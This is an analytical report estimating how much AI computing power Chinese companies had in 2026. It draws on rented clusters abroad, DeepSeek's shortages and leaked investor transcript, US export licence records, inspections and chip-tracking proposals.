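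The cluster run by Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, is better documented. In March 2026, Reuters summarised a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance and Aolani planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems, with roughly 36,000 chips, in Malaysia at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. The Tom's Hardware article *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* says Aolani would own and operate the systems. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal.

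At the time, Aolani was running only about $100 million of hardware, or 4% of the planned amount. An analyst who counted the whole planned cluster that month would have added 90,000 H100e when perhaps 4,000 were in place. Overcounting is probably a problem at other sites too, because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts lasting five to seven years.

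If ByteDance had 100 to 300 MW at Johor, the two Malaysian sites would supply 20% to 43% of ChinaTalk's median once Aolani's cluster was complete. These power figures are only illustrative, but they show why better information about ByteDance in Malaysia could change the estimate of the national total more than any of the smaller deals.

### Starting from the world's chips

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) started with all the AI chips sold since 2022 and removed those that Chinese companies could not be renting from a cloud company.

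| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Subtract chips used by leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| Subtract chips of smaller buyers that are not for rent | 9 million |

The 9 million is an upper bound, which Chinese companies could reach only if no bank, university or American start-up were renting any of these chips. King's lower bound is 670,000 H100e, the amount Chinese companies rent according to press reports and other public sources. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

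The upper bound is uncertain. King subtracts about 5 million H100e for the leading American developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. King's figure is higher partly because it includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026. It is also unclear how Google divides its chips between its own AI models, its other products and its cloud customers.

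But King's subtraction would not rule out any part of ChinaTalk's range even if the upper bound were corrected by a million or two. ChinaTalk's median is 11% of the 9 million, and the top of its range is 20%, or 1.8 million. To bring the upper bound down to 1.8 million, King would have to identify non-Chinese customers for four-fifths of the rentable chips.

ChinaTalk's median is only about 1.5 times King's lower bound, but both estimates rely on press reports about the same companies. If both counted the same known clusters, a multiplier of 1.5 for undiscovered use would explain the whole difference. Their closeness is therefore weak evidence of how much rented compute the press has missed.

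Another way to estimate rented compute is to subtract the compute in China from the amount Chinese companies seem to need. ChinaTalk separately estimates demand at about 2.8 million H100e, and its counts of lawful, smuggled and Chinese-made chips total about 1.8 million, which leaves 1 million for renting. This matches the Monte Carlo result, but any error in the other figures also affects the remainder. Moving the smuggling estimate from the bottom to the top of its published range would cut the remainder from 1.2 million to less than 100,000.

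### How renting affects other evidence

Rented chips could explain all the Blackwell traces that Unemployment Labs found in Chinese models. Its best estimates for the five training clusters total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, fewer than Tencent's 15,000 from the Japanese company alone. Tom's Hardware identifies the racks in Aolani's planned systems as GB200s, which would leave the 152-core trace found in Kimi K3, although news reports call the chips B200s. Chinese developers may also have Blackwells in China. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), two Chinese firms installed them in a Shanghai data centre.

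A rental contract does not always mean the chips are abroad. According to Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents. If the documents are accurate, those servers belong in an estimate of smuggled chips, even though Moonshot only rents them.

Renting can also make smuggling look larger than it is. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares the GPUs that leave Asian factories with those that companies report installing outside China, and attributes much of the gap to smuggling. It supports this with customs records in which servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, a typical price for an AI server. But the gap may also include chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese tenants, because an operator that hides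 its Chinese customers may also not report its cluster. The customs records exclude these chips.

A shortage of chips inside China is similarly ambiguous. A company may ration service to Chinese users while it has large clusters in Malaysia that it can't easily use to serve them. It could also run short because a foreign provider cut off its access, even if the number of chips in China hasn't changed.

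### Training or serving users

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use much of this compute for large-scale training, because of network delay. A reader of its article objected that network delay is not a barrier to training, and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad probably matter more.

The delay in sending data between China and Malaysia has little effect on a training run in Malaysia. During training, the chips exchange data constantly, but mostly with other chips in the same building. The link to China only has to carry the training data out, the finished model back and the engineers' instructions. Light in an optical fibre takes about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur and back, which an engineer starting a two-month run would hardly notice. Distance would be a serious problem only if a company split one training run between sites in China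 and Malaysia.

The training data for a language model is also small enough to send over a network. At about four bytes per token, LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion tokens would take up 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 31 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* describes a Chinese company that had far more data to move, 4,800 terabytes. Four engineers flew it from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur on 15 hard drives each. Sending it over the same connection would have taken 44 days, and the company worried that such a long transfer would attract attention. The engineers then used 300 rented Nvidia servers to build a model. If each server had eight chips, that was 2,400 chips, about as many as Unemployment Labs thinks Moonshot needed for K3.

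The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. According to TechSpot, the clusters they use typically contain chips from the H100 and A100 families. Training on H100-family chips would be consistent with the Hopper trace in Alibaba's recent Qwen models, but H800s in China would leave the same trace. ByteDance planned to use Aolani's cluster for research and development outside China and to serve its customers worldwide.

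The reader gave no evidence about the data-export rules, but the rules would plausibly affect some uses more than others. Developers pre-train mostly on text that is not personal data about Chinese users. Training on those users' conversations or answering their questions would be harder abroad, because the data would have to leave the country. Rented clusters are therefore probably more useful for pre-training and for serving foreign users than for serving people in China. An estimate of China's training capacity that leaves out these clusters will be too low.

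### After the November 2026 rule

ChinaTalk and King made their estimates before the United States restricted remote access. Data centres already above the new rule's threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 300 B200s, so all four deals in the table exceed it. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged, so the past legal status of these clusters is now less certain.

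The rule has already affected supply. Nvidia told partners to suspend server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as Yicai Global reported in *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips. AIAIAI.FYI says SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $80,000 per chip, that would be about 157,000 B200s, or 390,000 H100e, but some of these chips may never have been installed, and some of the customers may not be Chinese.

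SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and run inference abroad. The threshold gives them a reason to do this, because 300 B200s can serve users but are too few for a large training run.

Some operators with Chinese tenants are now trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. If smugglers buy them, the chips will become part of the stock inside China, and an analyst who still counts the old rental contract will count them twice.

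## Shortages at Chinese AI companies as evidence

A company that turns customers away has less computing capacity than they want at its current price. It may have few chips, or use may be growing faster than it can install them. For example, if a company starts the year with just enough chips, then doubles them while demand triples, it must turn away a third of that demand. A low price can have the same effect, and raising it would end the shortage without adding chips. An analyst therefore can't use a shortage to estimate how many chips a company has without a separate estimate of demand.

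### The DeepSeek transcript

The most detailed account of a shortage comes from an investor meeting that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held online during the company's first outside fundraising. Liang spoke for about four hours, and a Chinese transcript spread online in July 2026. The transcript mentions a model release at the end of April and another expected at the end of June, which fits a meeting in May.

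Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang, the founder, said the biggest gap between DeepSeek and American labs was resources, and that differences in talent, models and applications all came down to computing power. Zhang also reports that DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute, and that it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months.

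Liang also said that the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones. American labs don't publish this number, so the 800 billion figure is a competitor's estimate. In the transcript, Liang says that training such a model would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips. That is plausible, because training a model with 800 billion active parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which 50,000 GB300s could perform in about 45 days at 35% utilisation.

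According to Zhang, Liang also said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing power. This claim is harder to accept, because 50,000 Blackwells would cost $3.5 billion, less than half that amount, at the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs assumes. It makes more sense if Liang was including the experiments that come before a final run, which Cunningham thinks may use four-fifths or more of a development programme's compute.

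Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that Bloomberg had not verified it either. But people familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of the comments to investors. This suggests that the meeting took place and that the leak was at least partly accurate, although a distorted account could have caused the same frustration. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people saying Liang told investors to expect the first Huawei training chips as early as the fourth quarter. That supports the transcript's account of the Huawei partnership but not its numbers.

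The text also contains errors. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, translated part of the transcript and warned of possible mistakes. In its version, an investor asks about a coding agent reaching the "MILES/office level", which it interprets as a reference to DeepSeek's training software. The investor was more likely asking about Mythos and Opus, two of Anthropic's models. If those names were misheard, numbers could have been too. The Huawei figure is less likely to have been misheard because Liang gives it more than once, and its stated equivalent of 4,000 Nvidia chips matches the four-to-one ratio given elsewhere in the transcript.

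### How many chips DeepSeek had

If "H-series" means H100s or H800s, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips were about 1% of the stock that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If it means H20s, they were equivalent to only 3,000 H100s, which is hard to reconcile with Unemployment Labs' best estimate that V4-Pro's training cluster was equivalent to 5,000 to 6,250 H100s.

DeepSeek's spending is a rough check. *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites The Information's report that DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure from January to July 2026. It had spent about 1.2 billion yuan in all of 2025. At $70,000 per Blackwell, $1.6 billion would buy about 58,000 H100e. The true number must be lower, because the sum includes rent and other equipment, but DeepSeek could easily have bought most of the 20,000 chips by May and more afterwards.

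The same report suggests that DeepSeek owns most of what it paid for. DeepSeek had revenue of 475 million yuan in those seven months and a net loss of 715 million, which implies costs of about 1.2 billion. If the 11 billion had mostly been rent for the period, the loss would have been several times larger, unless DeepSeek had a lot of other income. DeepSeek probably spent most of the money on equipment, whose cost companies spread over several years, or on advance payments.

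DeepSeek was therefore spending about 16 times as much per month as in 2025 while its founder, Liang, was describing a shortage. An analyst would have been wrong to infer from Liang's complaint that DeepSeek's compute stock was stagnant or shrinking.

### The 16,000 Huawei chips

Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated about 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, roughly equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips. Most could not yet have arrived, because Huawei's 950 systems were due in the third or fourth quarter, according to the transcript.

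Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 has about half the performance of an H100, so the 16,000 chips would equal about 8,000 H100e. Liang's 4,000 Blackwells would equal 10,000 H100e. Cunningham compares the two makers' chips for different kinds of work and finds that the four-to-one ratio fits some kinds much better than others.

| Basis of comparison | Ascend 950s per Blackwell | Blackwells matched by 16,000 Ascends |
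|---|---|---|
| Liang's ratio | 4 | 4,000 |
| Inference | 2.9–3.3 | 4,800–5,500 |
| Raw computation | 4.5–5.1 | 3,100–3,600 |
| Training a large model | 8–10 | 1,600–2,000 |

The allocation is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes, and is only 1.5% of the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei sold more chips to bigger internet companies, which Liang said needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek had another source of chips, and an estimate of its stock based on Huawei's allocation would be much too low.

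How far 16,000 Ascends would go depends on how many tokens DeepSeek has to process. Cunningham estimates that its paying customers use 3 to 10 trillion a day, including the prompts and documents that the models read. As a rough check, DeepSeek's revenue averaged about $330,000 a day over the seven months to July, enough to pay for 1.2 trillion output tokens at the $0.28 per million it then charged for V4-Flash. Since prompt tokens are cheaper and prompts are usually much longer than answers, a total of several trillion tokens a day is plausible.

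Cunningham calculates that the Huawei chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran V4-Flash, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they all ran the larger V4-Pro. Cunningham puts Flash's share of DeepSeek's agentic traffic, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, at about 70%. If the same share applied to all traffic, the chips could handle roughly 6 to 10 trillion tokens a day. That would cover most of the estimated range, though the estimate leaves out DeepSeek's free chatbot.

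Adding 8,000 H100e, less than half a per cent of ChinaTalk's count for the country, could therefore end even a severe shortage in serving DeepSeek's paying customers.

### Prices and rationing

In May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, then at the end of June it announced a surcharge for busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). In August it raised its prices at all hours, explaining that it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*).

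| 2026 | V4-Pro, price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Before the May discount | About $3.48 (implied by the 75% cut) |
| After the discount | $0.87 |
| Surcharge announced in June | $1.77 at peak |
| From mid-August | $3.96 at peak, $1.98 at other times |

In August, DeepSeek began charging over four times as much at peak hours as it had the day before, but this was only about 14% more than the price before the discount, and at other times it charged much less than that original price. The increase could partly be explained by the discount having attracted more use than DeepSeek could serve. An analyst who saw only the August announcement might instead conclude that DeepSeek had suddenly run short.

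DeepSeek may also have wanted more revenue, since it was preparing to go public. In the transcript, Liang says that demand hardly responds to price at this level, so doubling the price would nearly double revenue. If so, the August price increase would have raised a lot of money without freeing many chips. Liang also says that sales to businesses are limited by demand, not by compute. In May, then, DeepSeek seems to have been short of compute mainly for research and training, and a shortage for serving customers may have come later.

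DeepSeek's different rates for busy and quiet hours are better evidence of a constraint. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026), the peak rate applies from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. A company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to discourage use during those seven hours.

If DeepSeek was running close to capacity, its traffic also gives an estimate of how many chips it had for serving customers. On the same 70% assumption, 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day would fully occupy about 5,000 to 27,000 Ascend 950s, or very roughly 1,500 to 9,000 Blackwells. This excludes chips used for training and for the free chatbot. This is the only way a shortage can help measure a chip stock, because traffic indicates capacity only if few of the chips are idle.

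Other Chinese companies have also limited sales or reported shortages. DeepSeek stopped selling new credit for its API, the service through which developers use its models, for almost three weeks in February 2025 because its servers were overloaded. In November 2025 Tencent told investors that it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the limited supply of AI chips. In January 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, capped daily sales of its coding subscription at a fifth of their previous level. Tencent's statement is the most direct evidence about chip supply, because it concerns chips the company could not buy. DeepSeek and Zhipu were responding to a surge of users, which could have overwhelmed even a much larger stock of chips.

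Not every company was under the same pressure to raise prices. DeepSeek introduced its surcharge during a price war, and 黄 lists Alibaba's cloud business among the competitors that had sharply cut their prices by September 2026. Alibaba may have had chips to spare, or it may have accepted losses to win customers. In either case, DeepSeek's higher prices don't show how severe shortages were across the industry.

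### Idle data centres

While some developers were short of chips, others could not fill their data centres. In July 2025 Reuters reported estimates that Chinese data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, after local governments had backed a building boom. The reported use of racks around Huawei's own campus at Horinger is higher, at 76%. In November 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025), but his prediction doesn't show that chips were idle at the time.

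Empty racks distort an estimate of the chip stock based on a building's power supply. If the racks are full, the estimate can be right even when most of the chips are idle.

Chips can sit idle during a shortage if they don't suit the work developers need done. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 910C does not support. Cunningham explains that DeepSeek has run its models on the 910C by converting them to 8-bit integers. This works for serving users, but the chip is still not a simple substitute for Nvidia's in training. Chips can also sit idle because of their age. Liang expected a Huawei chip to be worth running for at most three years, compared with five for an Nvidia chip, because newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

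Software has been another obstacle. In the transcript, Liang says that companies used to buy Chinese chips but got little use out of them, because the chips lacked the programming tools available for Nvidia's. Liang expected this problem to be largely solved within a year. If that happens, China's usable compute could grow considerably without any new chips, and an analyst looking only at prices or waiting lists might mistake the improvement for a jump in chip supply.

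Many of the idle chips are also too scattered, or held by organisations other than the developers that need them. Twenty data centres with 1,000 spare chips each would together have as many chips as Liang said DeepSeek had, but a developer couldn't easily train one model across them. Chips from different makers are hard to combine even in one building. Cunningham describes Chinese platforms that assign separate jobs to different kinds of chips, but finds little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' hardware. Scattered or mixed chips would be more useful for experiments or for serving users.

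Competition also spreads China's chips across more companies. According to The Low Down, Liang told investors that China had far too many companies building large models, while the United States had perhaps three, and that each Chinese company therefore had fewer resources. DeepSeek can use a rival's spare chips only if the rival is willing to rent them out.

Even a single company can have a shortage and idle chips on the same day. DeepSeek charges half price for 17 hours out of 24, presumably because many of its chips would otherwise be used less in the evening and overnight.

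### Shortages at American labs

American companies with far larger stocks of chips also run short. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs" and could not release GPT-4.5 to all its paying users at once. He expected to add tens of thousands of chips the following week, at least as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in total 15 months later.

The two companies' compute stocks differ much more than their complaints do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had up to 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, an average of about 1.3 million each. That is around 65 times the 20,000 in the transcript, so Liang may have understated the gap when he said DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the American companies' compute.

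Price differences also make visible shortages harder to compare. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable 5 model, according to Rai, more than 12 times DeepSeek's new peak price of $3.96 for V4-Pro. Anthropic's price deters some customers who would use Fable 5 heavily at DeepSeek's price, so their demand doesn't add to any visible shortage. If Anthropic cut its price to $3.96, it would probably face a severe shortage the same day, even with the same number of chips.

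## What governments can learn that analysts cannot

American officials can demand records that analysts don't have. They can order Nvidia to say who bought its servers, search a suspected smuggler's messages and visit a data centre to look for the chips. Most of what they learn stays secret until prosecutors file charges or Congress releases documents.

### Licence files

A company that wants to export a controlled chip to China has to tell the Commerce Department what it is selling, how many and to whom. The government rarely publishes these files, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the export control law to release some of them. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the department's export bureau, BIS, approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to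 Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

An analyst can't add the more than 879,000 AI chips approved for export to China to the country's stock, because BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). On 14 July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia's revenue implies that it later sold 80,000 to 109,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number approved. The approvals also cover a mix of Nvidia and AMD chips,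 so their total computing power is uncertain. They would equal 879,000 H100e if all the chips were H200s, nearly twice ChinaTalk's count of earlier lawful imports, but only about 132,000 H100e if they were all H20s.

The files are also only as reliable as the checks on the buyers. Two senior Democrats alleged in a letter posted by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that Commerce had approved sales to front companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

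The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule requires H200 exporters to report the buyer's name, the site's physical security, and how the buyer will screen its own customers. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also list any intended remote users who are in China or several other countries, or whose parent companies are based there. American cloud companies refused to give ChinaTalk this kind of customer list, though the rule covers only chips licensed under it. The exporter must also verify that cloud customers won't pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. Read literally, that could stop a customer from publishing its weights, which would deprive analysts of their best evidence on training runs.

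Exporters provide all this information before the chips leave the United States. The rule does not require regular reports after delivery, although BIS can add conditions to individual licences. The required laboratory test confirms the type of chip being exported, and the laboratory may test only a sample of each batch.

The November 2026 rule on remote access could give BIS similar information about chips abroad, because licence applications from data centres will presumably name their large Chinese customers. BIS would then have at least a partial list of the rented compute that ChinaTalk had to estimate.

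### Inspections and staff

In an end-use check, an official visits a buyer to confirm that it is genuine or still has the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 financial year counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-shipment check.

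These checks cover every kind of controlled product, and BIS does not say how many involved AI chips. Its agents also investigate crimes unrelated to chips, and the year's convictions included cases about guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela.

Officers at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. BIS had only 11 such officers abroad in 2025, according to congress.wiki (2025), so each would have made nearly 150 checks that year. Staffing in the United States is larger but still modest, with a total of 585 posts in the 2024 financial year, including 247 in enforcement and 218 in licensing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). For 2027, BIS asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million, including money for 290 more enforcement agents and 40 officers abroad,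 according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

More inspectors would help only if the chips stayed where the inspectors saw them. The Super Micro defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers. Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes another method. According to unnamed sources, suppliers' inspectors approved Blackwell servers in data centres outside China, and smugglers then dismantled the servers and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. If so, an inspection report that was accurate when written would soon have been wrong about which country the chips were in.

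### Company records, informants and intelligence

Investigators can also use the seller's records. In May 2025, a month before the inspection of Megaspeed in Singapore, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to the Justice Department. Neither department has said what the inspectors found, so outsiders still don't know where the roughly 50,000 missing chips went. Outsiders' estimate of Megaspeed's purchases does seem about right. C4ADS found imports worth $4.6 billion in trade records, and in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators put the purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024.

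Congress can obtain company records too. The head of the House China committee cited such records in January 2026 to argue that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). That supports DeepSeek's statement that it trained on H800s, but it does not rule out other chips.

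Informants can reveal shipments that records omit or falsify. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling, but the House still had to act, according to a May statement from Senator Warner's office (2026).

According to press reports cited in the Senate Finance Committee letter, US intelligence officials identified Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset who helped Chinese buyers get Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, who had a close relationship with her, disputes that she was an intelligence asset. The letter does not estimate how many chips were involved.

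The government may learn of smuggling that never leads to a public case. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, 2026) reports insiders' claims that cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. The Commerce and Justice departments point instead to 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration. If the insiders are right, public cases understate what investigators found. Epoch AI's detection rate might then be too high and its total too low.

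### Trackers in shipments

American authorities have hidden location trackers in some server shipments. Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips. The shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not establish how often authorities use such trackers.

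Trackers can show investigators a shipment's route and the warehouse where it ends up, which customs totals never do. But authorities use them only on selected shipments already under investigation, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), so even a complete list of the results would be weak evidence about shipments in general.

Trackers in randomly chosen shipments would be much more useful for a national estimate. If officials tracked 400 shipments at random and 40 ended up in China, they could estimate the diversion rate at about 10%, with a 90% interval of 7.5% to 12.5%. That would be far more precise than any public estimate of smuggling, provided smugglers did not find and remove the trackers.

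### Chips that report their location

A tracker in a box stops being useful once someone unpacks the server. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check the location of the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025), though some accounts wrongly say Congress approved it then. On 18 November it was still not law, and lawmakers were negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

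The committee's version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose inspections, company declarations or signals from the chips. Rehman objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler would have time to move things before inspectors arrived.

The signal-based option relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer near the chip's declared location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer times the exchange. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways:

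greatest distance in kilometres ≈ round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

Suppose a chip in Johor answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the computer, or 1,500 if the signal travels through the air at the speed of light. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

A slow reply proves much less, because one that takes 40 milliseconds could come from southern China or from Johor over a congested network. To show that a chip was in China, officials would need a computer close to the chip to receive a fast reply from it. The check is also harder near a border. In Hanoi, less than 200 kilometres from China, only a reply within a millisecond or so would show that the chip was not in China, and the chip's own processing could take longer than that.

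A smuggler can keep a chip offline. If every exported chip had to respond to regular checks, the number that did not respond would be a rough upper limit on how many had been diverted, but it would include broken chips and spares in storage. With a million chips abroad and 1% not responding for innocent reasons, officials would have 10,000 to look into. A former BIS agent makes a similar objection in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), predicting many "false positives" and recommending more money for ordinary investigations.

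Someone who extracted the secret key could also answer from another computer in the approved place. Even a perfect check would miss Huawei's chips and chips smuggled before the requirement began. It would also miss any Chinese customer renting a chip in Johor, since the chip really would be there.

The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a way into the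 chips.

### The accusation against DeepSeek

Officials have said little in public about how much compute China has. Apart from Commerce's low figure for Huawei's output, their best-known claims concern particular companies. In February 2026, a senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official released no evidence and, according to Arab News, would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips.

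Nine months later, the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models supported part of the accusation:

| What the official said | Later public evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained the model on Blackwells | Starting values of both V4 models match Blackwell |
| The chips were probably in Inner Mongolia | None from the weights, which don't record location |
| DeepSeek would remove signs of American chips | It left hundreds of rows of starting values in V4-Flash |
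| The model probably learned from American models' answers | None from the starting values |

The match makes the central claim very likely, at least if the official meant V4. It does not show how DeepSeek got access to the chips, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges, but the unconfirmed transcript in which DeepSeek's founder mentions "noncompliant chips" suggests smuggling.

Being right about Blackwell also doesn't prove that the official had good secret intelligence. The Information had reported DeepSeek's use of smuggled Blackwells in December 2025, and the official could have relied on that report or its sources. The claim about Inner Mongolia would be a better test because it gives a place to check. So far no one has published evidence of Blackwells at a DeepSeek site there.

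### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

The governments of the three main transit points can each observe a different part of the trade. Taiwan's manufacturers build many of the servers, so its authorities can find out what left the factory and who the first buyer was. Malaysia can compare import declarations with the contents of its data centres and with the permits it now requires for exporting American AI chips. Singapore, where companies such as Megaspeed have their headquarters, can demand contracts and bank records showing who paid.

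Neither Taiwan nor Malaysia can see a smuggled server's whole route alone. Taiwan may record a genuine sale to Malaysia and not know about a later shipment to China. Malaysia may find an empty rack without learning who paid for the missing server. If the governments matched serial numbers, they could narrow down which servers had disappeared and when, unless smugglers had moved the labels to dummy servers.

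Their laws also differ from American ones. Singapore's $390 million server case is a fraud prosecution, and a seller who was honest about the destination might have broken American export rules without committing fraud.

### A classified estimate

Outsiders can't know whether the US government has a classified estimate of China's total compute, or how good any such estimate is. The government has an obvious use for one and access to better sources than any analyst. But outsiders can infer little about its secret claims from its public ones, because officials decide which to release and may withhold the best-supported claims to protect a source.

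With good intelligence, a government would still have to estimate China's total stock of AI chips. An agency that obtained DeepSeek's inventory could know almost exactly how many chips that company had, but it would have to estimate the holdings of hundreds of other companies, universities and government bodies.

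## Combining the evidence into a national total

ChinaTalk has made the fullest public attempt at a national total, using two separate estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips China had obtained by every route, while Nick Corvino estimated how much work China's AI systems do and calculated how many chips that would take. They compared results only after finishing, and both estimates came to about 2.8 million H100e.

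This match is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would normally be, mainly because of the last step in Corvino's calculation.

### Adding up the chips

Zakaria's total has four parts, which mostly cover the years up to the end of 2025.

| H100e | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 395,000 | 463,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 193,500 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
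| Chips made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Total in China | 1,148,500 | 1,819,000 | 3,015,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Total available to Chinese firms | 1,748,500 | 2,845,000 | 4,815,000 |

Uncertainty about rented and smuggled chips accounts for more than three-quarters of the width of the final range. Smuggling raises the high end the most. Chinese production affects the low end more than smuggling does, because Huawei's chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest.

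Zakaria gives the final range, 1.8 to 4.8 million, as a 90% interval. Like the smuggling range, it is probably too wide, because it comes from adding the four low ends together and the four high ends together. If the four errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

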